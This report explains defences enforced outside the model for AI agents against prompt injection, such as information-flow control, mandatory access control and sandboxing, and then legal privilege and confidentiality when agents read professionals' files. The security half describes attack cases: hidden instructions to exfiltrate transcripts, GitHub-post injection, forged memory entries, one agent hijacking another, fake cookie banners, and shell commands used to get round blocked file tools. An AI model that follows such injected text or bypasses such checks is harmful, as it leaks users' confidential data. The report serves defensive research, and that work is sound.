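A limit on which folders an agent can open still works after a stranger's document has deceived the agent, because macOS checks each file request independently of the model. Other defences enforced outside the model also limit what the agent can do when it fails to recognise an attack.

### An instruction and an enforced rule

A lawyer might write "Never share client files" in her agent's standing instructions. The model will usually follow this instruction, but it may send the files if someone later claims by email that the client has asked for them.

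An enforced rule is code that runs between the model and its tools. The model can still produce a call to send a client file, but the code checks the file and recipient against a list that nothing in the email can change, and blocks the call.

In 1972, the computer security researcher James Anderson described three requirements for such a checkpoint, called a reference monitor. Every action must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and people must be able to verify that it works. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied these criteria to AI agents and found that rules written in the prompt meet none of them.

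Rules in code can fail too. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that they checked access within individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it with a shell command. Similarly, blocking the lawyer's mail tool achieves little if her agent can also run a program that sends mail.

### Principles from operating systems

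Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's runtime should assume that an attacker may trick the model at any time, as an operating system assumes about a user, and must stay secure even then. They apply several old principles to agents.

Isolation keeps one task from reading or changing another's data. Programs on a computer have separate memory, but Pirch and colleagues studied four agents and found that none deliberately kept the results of different tools apart. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs.

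The principle of least privilege (meaning access rights, not legal privilege) is to give each part of a system only the access its job requires. For example, a skill that reports the weather doesn't need access to private email.

Separation of duties means that the part of the agent that reads text from strangers shouldn't also control access to files. In all four agents, the file checks ran with the same rights as the code that processed incoming text. Every action also has to pass a checkpoint, which means that the agent can reach files, network connections and credentials only through a few narrow interfaces.

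### A machine with only the task's files

The simplest way to apply these principles is to run the agent in an isolated environment. This can be a virtual machine or a container, which is lighter because it shares the core of the host's operating system. The researcher could copy a stranger's document into a virtual machine, have an agent summarise it there, and then delete the machine. If the document contains a hidden instruction to find interview transcripts, the agent won't find any because they aren't stored on that machine.

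NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw in a container, where some folders are read-only and the agent has no direct access to stored credentials. IronClaw isolates individual tools and gives them access only to a workspace folder.

How much a virtual machine protects depends on what the user puts inside it. If the researcher signs in to her mailbox there so that the agent can send her the summary, the agent can also reach her lawyer's advice. A folder shared with the laptop can cause the same problem. She also can't keep the document and the interviews apart if she wants the agent to compare them.

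Isolation does little to protect the agent's own memory. Chen and colleagues found that malicious notes are hard to tell from useful ones, and the operating system has the same difficulty. The researcher can avoid this problem by using a virtual machine and deleting it, along with its memory file, after each task.

### Network allowlists

An allowlist restricts an agent to contacting only the servers on the list. If a hijacked agent tries to send words from a transcript to an attacker by putting them in the address of a page on the attacker's server, the connection fails.

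NemoClaw was the only one of the four agents that filtered traffic at the network level and the only one that stopped Pirch and colleagues from fetching an arbitrary web page. IronClaw has an allowlist for its enclosed tools, but the same attack succeeded against it. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker blocked on one channel will try another, so the limits have to cover browsing, email, messaging and shell commands.

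Even NemoClaw sent messages to outsiders. If an allowlist includes a messaging service, the agent can reach anyone with an account on that service, including an attacker. A second list could name the accounts the agent may write to, which would stop it from messaging anyone else. The researcher's list could contain only her editor and her lawyer.

How much an allowlist helps depends on the task. An agent summarising a document needs to contact only the model's server, or no server if the model runs on the laptop. But an agent doing open-ended web research has to reach sites that nobody can list in advance.

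### Mandatory access control

Ordinary permissions usually let the owner of the data decide who gets access. Mandatory access control applies system-wide rules that individual programs can't waive. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, a version built for agents.

Someone first labels each tool. The labels record whether the tool acts on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether the tool's output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of which output has flowed where. Before each new tool call, it searches the graph for a forbidden path. Two of its rules amount to this:

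- If unfiltered text from an external tool has flowed towards a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity, refuse the call.
- If highly sensitive personal data has flowed towards the email tool, refuse the call.

The email rule would stop the agent from emailing the researcher's transcripts, whether the call resulted from an attack or a model error. It would also block the email if she asked the agent to send a transcript to a co-author.

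SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids. As written, neither rule covers a tool labelled as only reading web pages, even though the address it requests can carry stolen text. Ji and colleagues present their rules as a starting point for others to extend. A rule can prompt the user instead of blocking the call, and the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. Matt Robb's Muse gave out his home address after a similar choice.

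### The flow rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is.

For a piece of data x, let R(x) be the set of people who may read it. Let I(x) be T if x comes from a trusted source and U if it doesn't. When an agent combines x and y, for example in a summary, the result gets these labels:

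R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

I(x, y) = T if I(x) = I(y) = T, and U otherwise

Only people allowed to read both originals may read the summary, and the whole summary is untrusted if either original is. FIDES can then apply two rules before each tool call.

1. **Secrecy:** the agent may send x to a destination whose readers form the set D only if D ⊆ R(x), meaning that everyone at the destination may read x.
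2. **Trust:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if the choice of the action and all of its details have the label T.

Under the secrecy rule alone, an injected instruction could still make the agent send an unfinished draft to an editor cleared to read it. The trust rule alone would let secret data leave whenever no untrusted text was involved, on the assumption that the user intended it.

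### The flow rule applied to the researcher's task

A stranger sends the researcher a long report. She asks her agent, "Summarise this and tell me where it contradicts my interviews." On page 40, the stranger has hidden an instruction to email him the interview transcripts.

The report gets the labels "untrusted" and "anyone may read", and the interviews get "trusted" and "only the researcher may read". A basic agent under both rules would proceed as follows.

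| Step | Labels of the context window | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher makes her request | Trusted; anyone | None needed |
| The agent opens the report | Untrusted; anyone | Allowed, because reading is not a consequential action here |
| The agent opens the interviews | Untrusted; only the researcher | Allowed, for the same reason |
| The model follows page 40 and calls the mail tool | Untrusted; only the researcher | Refused: the stranger may not read the interviews, and untrusted text may have influenced the call |
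| The agent shows the researcher its comparison | Untrusted; only the researcher | Allowed, because she may read it |

The software blocks the email without detecting the hidden instruction, so it would block the same call however the stranger had worded page 40.

If the researcher asks the agent to email the comparison to her editor, the software also blocks the email. Page 40 is still in the context window, so the software can't determine whether the model is following her instructions or the stranger's. The editor also isn't on the list of people who may read the interviews.

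The example assumes that the model runs on the researcher's laptop or that she is willing to let its provider read the interview. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe what an agent sends to its model, and they apply the rules only before tool calls. If the researcher has promised a source that no company will see the interview, she breaks that promise when the agent adds it to a hosted model's context window. To prevent this, the software would have to apply the secrecy rule before each request to the model as well as before tool calls.

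### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

FIDES can carry out some of these refused requests by hiding the report from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. The runtime stores the report under a name, such as #report, and gives the planner only that name. The planner then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise #report. The runtime stores the output as #summary, and the planner calls the mail tool with the editor's address and #summary as the text.

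The planner has read only the researcher's request, so its choice of tool and address is trusted. A finer version of the trust rule allows untrusted text in the body of the email. Text on page 40 can therefore distort the summary, but it can't redirect the email. The secrecy rule still applies, so the agent can send the editor a summary of the report alone, but it can't send him a comparison with the interviews until the researcher clears him to read it.

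Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the report before it can continue. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer because the stranger has influenced only one bit. But these exceptions add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases (2^20).

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also has a planner and a second model without tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs it, records where each value came from and checks the security policies at every tool call. For the researcher's request, the program would open the report and the interviews, compare them and display the result. The program would have no line that sends email, so the text on page 40 couldn't trigger an email.

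*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which planned branch the agent takes but can't add a new one.

Injected text can still supply a false value. Ji and colleagues tested this with a smart-home agent protected by CaMeL. The owner asked the agent to grant her daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted his own ID, and the agent gave him access to the front door. The researcher takes a similar risk if she says, "Send my questions to the contact address in the report." A strict trust rule would block this request because the address is untrusted, even if it were genuine.

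*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems leave much the same cases unsolved, including one in which the user asks for a payment that a document specifies. It treats these cases as a limit of information-flow defences in general. The paper also tested CaMeL without policy checks. When given the task "read a file and follow its instructions precisely", the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which branch ran.

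### Labels on tools, and wrong labels

Labelling every document takes a lot of work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labelling tools instead. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers mark whether each tool reads confidential sources and whether it writes to confidential destinations, and the gateway tracks what each session has accessed.

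Ntousakis describes an attack that starts with a post in a public GitHub repository. The post contains instructions for the agent to collect information from the owner's private repositories and publish it. Once the agent has read the public post, SAMOS blocks it from opening a private repository in the same session.

With this policy, the researcher's agent could not open her interviews after reading the stranger's report. This is safer than blocking the email later, because the interviews never enter the context window. But it also prevents the agent from making the comparison she asked for.

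A tool that opens any file can't have a single correct label. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the label of each item it opens, or that developers could split the tool in two. The researcher might then have one for downloaded files and another for interviews.

The software enforces a label whether or not it is correct. An unnecessarily strict label blocks legitimate work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent raised two false alarms when an agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after consulting Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered". A label that is too lenient does more harm. If software treats everything in the Documents folder as trusted and the researcher saves the stranger's report there, the text on page 40 has the same authority as her instructions.

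Even labeling the interviews "trusted" is debatable, because a hostile source could include an instruction in his answers. She could label everything untrusted and secret, but the agent could then do little except show her text.

Someone also has to assign the labels. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label the tools in one benchmark and had people check the results. A company can pay someone to do this, but a freelance journalist would probably have to accept the developer's labels.

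### Agents that work through the screen

A rule can check the recipient and text of a call such as "send email". An agent that operates the screen instead produces calls such as "click at 412, 630". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of computer-use agents that a click can also exercise a lot of authority, for instance when it confirms a deletion.

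Labelling the agent's input is also hard. If a screenshot shows an advertisement next to a transcript, a single label has to mark the whole picture as both untrusted and secret. Under the flow rule, the agent can then do almost nothing with the picture except show it to the researcher.

*AC4A* (2026) presents a permission system that can restrict an agent's access down to individual resources. It uses the same kind of permission for agents that call tools and agents that operate a browser. Its developers acknowledge that access control alone can't stop attacks such as phishing.

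Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that work through the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to plan for everything the agent might find there. For example, the plan might include a step to find and click the close button if a cookie banner is visible. A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for the email and calendar tasks in an earlier benchmark.

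The separation also improves privacy. The planner can run on a provider's server while the second model runs on the researcher's laptop, so the provider doesn't see the interviews on her screen.

The design prevents hidden text from adding actions to the plan, but an attacker can still steer the agent into the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They added two defences: comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking another model for a second opinion. The code comparison stopped the attack in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones. The other model had difficulty telling fake banners from genuine ones, and an attack that altered the pixels of an advertisement got past both defences.

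### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The table compares the published results. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents against planted injections, API-Bank tests ordinary tool use, and OSWorld consists of tasks in desktop applications.

| Design | Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAgent, January 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | InjecAgent, AgentDojo, API-Bank | None succeeded; without SEAgent, 39.14% did on AgentDojo | 68.29% correct on API-Bank, against 72.97% without SEAgent |
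| FIDES, May 2025 (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1 | None succeeded with suitable policies | 8% more completed than by a basic planner with GPT-4o, 16% more with o1 |
| CaMeL, rerun in 2026 (*The LLMbda Calculus*) | Models including MiMo-v2.5 | None succeeded with policies on; some did with policies off | Usefulness collapsed with policies on |
| CaMeL for screens, January 2026 (Foerster and colleagues) | OSWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Added instructions ruled out by design; both steering attacks succeeded | 31 of 109 completed at the first attempt, 62 within five |
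| SAMOS, May 2026 (Ntousakis) | One GitHub case | Blocked | Not measured |

The zeros in the attack column differ from a low rate achieved by training or filters, because an attacker can reword an injection until a model accepts it, but rewording doesn't change the injection's label. The zeros still depend on correct labels and on rules that cover the attack. Without the policies in FIDES, every planner that Costa and colleagues tested allowed practical attacks.

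SEAgent's average obscures a large loss in correctness on tasks that involve two tools, such as summarising a report and emailing the summary. On API-Bank, its correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39 to 50.00 per cent. In a version of the test that combined each conversation into a single request, it fell only from 79.27 to 71.34 per cent.

FIDES's gains are measured against a basic planner, which can do little under strict policies once it has read an untrusted email. With the policies off, hiding text from the planner reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and newer ones may plan better without seeing the text.

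The 109 OSWorld tasks were the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With the protection, it completed 57 per cent of them within five attempts, but 28 per cent on the first. A user who ran a task five times would have to work out which attempt had succeeded, and a failed attempt might already have changed the user's files. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it consulted the planner again at every step.

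Rules that block ordinary tasks can also weaken security, because users may turn them off, and CaMeL without its policies let attacks through. The trade-off between security and usefulness may not be permanent. In the comparison in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a newer system called Randori was nearly as secure as CaMeL with its policies on and about as useful as an unprotected agent. Independent tests would have to confirm this.

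### What the newest designs leave open

FIDES stops secret data from flowing directly to an outsider, but an outsider can still draw conclusions from what the agent does. If an agent opens one website when the interviews mention the port authority and another when they don't, the owner of either site learns something about the interviews without receiving any of their text. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding most outside actions once an agent has read anything secret. Their guarantee also doesn't cover clues such as the timing and size of network traffic.

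Labels can be lost between sessions. Li and colleagues inserted a forged entry into the saved conversations of the three coding agents. When they resumed the conversations, all three loaded the entry as a message from the user. An information-flow system that trusted the saved conversation would treat an attacker's words as the user's request.

Agents can also pass requests to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* credits CaMeL with control-flow integrity for a single agent. Ji and colleagues installed a web search agent with hidden malicious instructions alongside an agent that controlled a door lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent did. SEAgent blocked this attack because its graph included messages between agents. However, this defence required the search agent to be labelled as unverified, and a user who installs an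 agent from a shop may assume that the shop has checked it.

None of these rules stops the agent from mistakenly sending a file to someone who is allowed to read it. If the researcher asks her agent to send the editor chapter two and it attaches her notes on another source, the software will allow the email as long as the editor is allowed to read both files.

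## Professional secrecy and legal privilege

The law often determines who may read a professional's files, and software can enforce those limits. Three kinds of protection may apply to the researcher's files. People tend to call all of them "confidentiality", but an agent can breach one without breaching the others.

| | Duty of confidence | Legal privilege | Non-disclosure agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
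| Origin | Professional rules, statute or a relationship of trust | The law of evidence and procedure | A contract |
| Who owes or holds it | The professional owes it to the client, patient or source | The client holds it, and the lawyer asserts it for the client | Whoever signed owes it to the other party |
| Effect | Forbids the professional to reveal the secret or guard it carelessly | Lets the holder refuse a demand from a court or an official | Lets the other party sue over a disclosure |
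| What breaks or ends it | Deliberate or careless disclosure breaches it; consent or a legal order can lift it | Waiver by the client, or loss of confidentiality | Disclosure to anyone the contract doesn't allow; a court order usually overrides it |

A lawyer who emails a researcher advice about what she may publish has a duty to keep that advice secret, but the researcher doesn't, because the secret is her own. If she forwards the email to a friend, she breaches no duty but may lose the privilege. If a thief copies it from the lawyer's badly secured laptop, the lawyer has probably breached his duty, but the privilege normally survives because nobody chose to disclose the advice.

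She has promised secrecy to the sources she interviewed, but lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover what they told her. A company might also have shown her documents under a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements usually list who else may see the material, and the list is unlikely to include an AI provider. Many allow the recipient to share documents with her "agents", but this means people or firms that act for her, so a product doesn't qualify just because its maker calls it an agent.

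### What American lawyers have to do

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies them to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars cite it.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and where it fails, but not to become experts. How closely they must check the output depends on the tool and the task.

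Before entering a client's information into an AI tool, a lawyer has to consider who else might see it, including colleagues who shouldn't. If the tool learns from what users enter, the information might appear in an answer to someone else, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, how it could harm the client and what the client would gain.

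Managing lawyers have to supervise both staff and suppliers. They have to set rules for the use of AI, train people to follow them, and check how a supplier secures and retains the data.

Opinion 512 mostly concerns lawyers who decide to enter information into an AI tool. An OS-level agent may open a client's email while sorting the inbox, without the lawyer making any such decision. A more general provision of the model rules fits this case better, because it requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised or accidental disclosure whether or not the lawyer entered anything.

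The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. It warns that an agent may have continuous access to email, messages and client files, and could carry information from one client's matter into another's. Under the guidance, lawyers must limit that access, must not let an agent send out client information on its own without safeguards and human review, and can't rely on general marketing assurances about confidentiality.

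California also expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates can change it, as iOS 27.2 did when it let Siri AI read more content. The state is also considering changes to the official comments on its binding rules, according to the Daily Journal's *New guidance proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

Other state bars have applied existing duties to agents. The Oregon State Bar answered "Yes, qualified" when asked whether law firms could let autonomous agents talk to prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Alabama's opinion also covers agents and creates no new obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

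### England and the European bars

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. The rule makes no exception for software, so a solicitor whose agent passes a client's email to an AI provider must be able to justify the disclosure. In guidance updated in November 2025, the Bar Council warned barristers against sharing privileged or confidential information with generative AI systems. Under guidance from the same autumn, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world.

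In *Munir* (2026), a case about false citations in legal papers, the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It considered closed tools such as Microsoft's Copilot safe in this respect.

This misdescribes the technology, because the public can't read a user's conversations with ChatGPT. It also fits badly with the English rule that a client can show privileged material to someone in confidence, for a limited purpose, and keep the privilege against everyone else. The Privy Council confirmed that rule in *B v Auckland District Law Society* (2003). The tribunal wasn't resolving a dispute over privilege, so another court could disagree with it, but a solicitor would be unwise to count on that.

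In continental Europe, professional secrecy is above all a duty, and breaching it can be a crime. French and German law both provide for up to a year in prison, and French law adds a fine of €15,000. German law lets lawyers use outside service providers, but the lawyer must choose the provider carefully, give it only the information it needs and bind it to secrecy by contract. A provider abroad must offer comparable protection. A German lawyer who connected her work mailbox to a consumer agent by accepting its standard terms would probably not have the required secrecy contract.

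In its October 2025 guide, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe advises lawyers not to enter client data into generative AI tools unless adequate safeguards are in place.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, an American executive, knew in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used the consumer version of Claude to write reports on what the government might charge him with and what he could argue in his defence. His lawyers hadn't told him to do this. The information he entered included things he had learned from them, and he later shared the reports with them. When the FBI searched his home in November 2025, it seized about 31 of these documents.

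In *United States v. Heppner*, a 17 February opinion of the federal court in Manhattan, Rakoff (2026) explained why prosecutors could read the documents. Attorney-client privilege, the American form of privilege for legal advice, requires that a communication be between client and lawyer, that both keep it confidential, and that it serve to obtain or give legal advice. The documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements.

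Claude isn't a lawyer, and for Rakoff that alone defeated the privilege claim. The documents weren't confidential either, partly because Heppner had communicated with a third party and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train Claude on what users typed and to disclose data to regulators and in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena.

The purpose of the conversations was harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers said he had wanted to prepare for talking to them. Rakoff wrote that if they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like an expert who assists a lawyer, whose help the privilege can cover. But Heppner had acted on his own, and sending unprivileged documents to a lawyer afterwards doesn't make them privileged.

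Heppner also relied on work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that this protection exists to shelter lawyers' thinking. Heppner's reports later influenced the defence strategy, but they didn't reflect his lawyers' thinking when he wrote them, and the lawyers hadn't asked for them.

The judge wrote in a footnote that even if the lawyers' advice Heppner typed into Claude was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party. The footnote answers an argument that his lawyers made only in passing, so other judges may give it little weight. But if they follow it, the researcher could lose the privilege in her lawyer's email by pasting it into a chatbot and asking what it means.

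Mondaq's *Using AI Without Waiving Privilege* defends the ruling as consistent with established law, because a client who forwards a privileged email to a friend generally loses the privilege too. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) objects that a lawyer's searches on the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis can also reveal her strategy to a company, yet courts have not held that using them waives privilege.

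### Rulings that protected AI material

Four other trial-level rulings in 2026 protected what people had written with AI.

| Case | Who used the AI | What the court protected | What it still required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The plaintiff's AI material about the lawsuit | Nothing |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | His AI-assisted preparation | The tool's name; no confidential case documents in mainstream AI tools |
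| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | The head of a company that had lawyers | ChatGPT conversations about the case | Pages that weren't work product, and all discovery documents shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | The whole ChatGPT account, which the other side had demanded from OpenAI | None reported |

Warner differs from Heppner mainly on what counts as disclosing the material. The judge in Warner wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. A party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

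Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, added that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had therefore given up all confidentiality. She thought privacy arguably deserved more protection with AI than with email, because chatbots invite people to confide in them. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, followed this reasoning. The National Law Review's *Texas Judge Suggests Non-Lawyer AI ‘Chats’ May Be Protected Attorney Work Product* reports that the Texas judge expressly disagreed with Heppner. The Texas rules protect material prepared "by or for a party", so it didn't matter that no lawyer had written it.

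Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call Heppner the "lone outlier". That is fair for work product but not for attorney-client privilege, because none of the four rulings was decided on that privilege. The judge in Warner didn't address it, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*. The distinction matters because a client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the privileged communication with almost any outsider, whereas work-product protection usually survives unless the material is likely to reach an opponent.

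The four rulings therefore help the researcher less than they seem to. Work-product protection requires an actual or expected lawsuit. If she asks her lawyer whether a chapter is safe to publish and nobody has threatened to sue, she may have only attorney-client privilege, and Heppner is the ruling that discusses it.

Work-product protection has limits even during a lawsuit. In late 2026, a federal judge held that the AI prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions and subject to disclosure, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

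### When an agent reads the lawyer's email in the background

Suppose that in March the researcher connects a hosted agent to her mailbox to keep track of her travel bookings. In June, her lawyer emails her about the draft. The agent reads this message, as it reads all her mail, and without being asked notes in its memory that chapter three may be defamatory. If a man described in that chapter later sues her, he might be able to demand the email because she has shared it with the agent's provider. Arnold & Porter consider this untested but think that Heppner makes the risk real.

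The email is between a client and her lawyer, and its purpose is legal advice, so two of the problems in Heppner don't arise. Only its confidentiality is in doubt, which makes the provider's terms even more important than they were in that case.

The argument for waiver is that the researcher herself connected the mailbox and accepted the terms, and if those terms let the provider train on her mail or disclose it, she had no good reason to expect secrecy. Heppner presumably didn't intend to give up any privilege either. American courts have reasoned similarly about employees who write to their own lawyers from a work account. Since *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), many have considered whether the employer banned personal use, whether it monitored the mail or had a right to read it, and whether the employee knew. An employee can lose the privilege under this test without deciding to show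 the employer an email.

The argument against waiver starts from the rule that only voluntary disclosure waives privilege. Heppner chose the words he typed, but the researcher made no choice about her lawyer's message, which didn't exist when she connected the mailbox. A human secretary sorting her post could normally see such a letter without destroying the privilege.

The treatment of ordinary cloud email also supports her position. Providers have long stored messages and scanned them automatically, for example for spam. In 2008, the New York State Bar Association's ethics committee allowed lawyers to use a service that scanned mail to select advertisements, provided that no other person read it. Under New York and California statutes, a message doesn't lose its privilege merely because it is electronic and the people who deliver it may have access to it.

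An agent differs from a mail service in ways that a court could find important. New York's statute refers to people who are necessary to deliver or facilitate the communication, and the lawyer's email would have arrived without the agent. Unlike a spam filter, the agent also restates the advice in a note, keeps the note for months and may draw on it when writing to somebody else. A human secretary might do all this, but she works under the client's control and usually owes the client a duty of confidence, while the provider's duties depend on its terms.

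Whether using an agent discloses confidential email should depend partly on the agent's design. If the model and its memory stay on the laptop, no outsider receives the email, so there is little basis for claiming disclosure. If the company that hosts the mailbox also runs the agent, no new company receives the text, although different terms may apply to how the text is handled. The risk is greatest when a separate company reads the mailbox under consumer terms.

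Much of the reasoning about confidentiality in Heppner would not apply under an enterprise contract that forbids training on the data and restricts disclosure. Such a contract might still let the provider obey a court order, but so do the terms of ordinary email services. However, enterprise contracts generally cover an organisation's accounts, while personal agents are almost always consumer products, as Arnold & Porter point out. A law firm that negotiates such terms for its own mail may still have a client who connects her private mailbox to a consumer agent.

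The argument against waiver seems stronger. If courts found waiver, people could lose their privilege through a product they had connected for something as harmless as hotel bookings, and their lawyers would have no way to notice. But a judge could easily rely on the footnote in Heppner to find waiver when the product has consumer terms. A client who sees the agent repeat her lawyer's advice and leaves the mailbox connected would probably also be in a weaker position than one who never learns that the agent has read it.

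If the agent belongs to the lawyer instead, the client has disclosed nothing. The right to waive privilege belongs to the client, though American courts differ on when a lawyer's carelessness can cause the privilege to be lost. The lawyer may have breached the duty of confidence even if the communications remain privileged.

### Journalists' sources

Journalists have a professional duty to keep their promises to sources, and many countries support this duty with a legal right to refuse to identify the source. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Goodwin v United Kingdom* (1996) that an order to reveal a source violates freedom of expression unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The United States has no federal statute granting this right. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries, although most states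 give them some protection.

An agent can copy a source's identity to its provider's server, outside the journalist's control. The European Media Freedom Act, whose rules on sources have applied since August 2025, protects journalists and people who may know about their sources through a regular or private relationship with them or their newsroom. It is unclear whether the provider of a journalist's agent would qualify. If it doesn't, a note linking a code name to a real person may have less protection on the provider's server than in the journalist's notebook. Disclosure law governs how authorities can obtain such records from providers.

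### Patients

Doctors owe patients a duty of confidence almost everywhere, but that duty doesn't always come with a legal privilege. England has no doctor-patient privilege, and American federal courts recognise one for psychotherapy but not for medicine in general.

The main American rule on disclosing patient information is the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It generally requires a clinic to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, before a supplier handles patient information on its behalf. The contract restricts what the supplier may do with the data. An agent that reads notifications on a doctor's phone may send a message such as "Ms Lee's biopsy is back" to an AI provider with no such contract. That would probably be an unlawful disclosure even if no person at the company read the message.

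The patient's own agent may read the same message without breaching HIPAA, because the law applies to health providers, insurers and their suppliers, and patients may share their records with anyone they like.

### Research participants

An ethics committee approves a project based on what the researcher says she will do with the data. In the United States, the Common Rule governs most federally funded research on people. It requires adequate measures to protect confidentiality and a consent form that explains how far the records will remain confidential. The rule does not cover some interview work, such as journalism and oral history about particular people.

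If a consent form says that only the research team will see the interview transcripts, that statement is no longer true once an agent sends a page of them to a hosted model. The researcher would have to ask the ethics committee to approve the agent before using it on the transcripts. She might also need new consent from the people she has already interviewed.

A promise of confidentiality may also fail in court. Researchers on Boston College's Belfast Project promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay secret until they died. British authorities later requested some of the recordings for a murder investigation, and in 2012 an American appeals court rejected the researchers' attempt to stop the handover.

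A certificate of confidentiality gives American researchers much stronger protection. Studies funded by the National Institutes of Health receive one automatically, and researchers can apply for one for other studies on sensitive health-related subjects. The statute protects identifiable information and "all copies thereof" from legal process, which should include a copy that an agent has kept. However, the certificate does not bind foreign officials when a researcher conducts interviews in their country.

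## Data protection, disclosure orders and platform rules

Data protection law in the EU and the UK protects people even if they have no relationship with whoever handles their data, whereas professional secrecy arises from a relationship, such as the one between a lawyer and a client. If the researcher's agent reads a message in which her editor mentions his daughter's illness, data protection law protects the daughter, although neither the researcher nor the agent's provider has ever dealt with her.

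### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the UK GDPR, distinguish between controllers, which decide why and how personal data is used, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf and follow its instructions. Collecting, storing and consulting data all count as processing, so the law applies to a provider even if only software reads the message.

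The researcher's university is usually the controller if she conducts interviews as part of her job, but she is the controller if she works freelance. The provider's role depends on the product and its terms.

| How the agent reads the message | Controller for the researcher's use | Provider's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The university buys the agent, and the provider acts only on its instructions | The university | Processor |
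| She connects a consumer agent to her work mailbox | The university, or she herself if she is freelance or acts for her own purposes | Controller for what it does for its own purposes, such as training; debatable for the rest |
| The model and its memory run entirely on her laptop | The university or she herself | Usually none, because it receives no data |
| She uses a consumer agent only for private mail | Nobody, because household use is exempt | The law still applies to it |

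A processor needs a contract that requires it to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Consumer terms rarely include all of these requirements.

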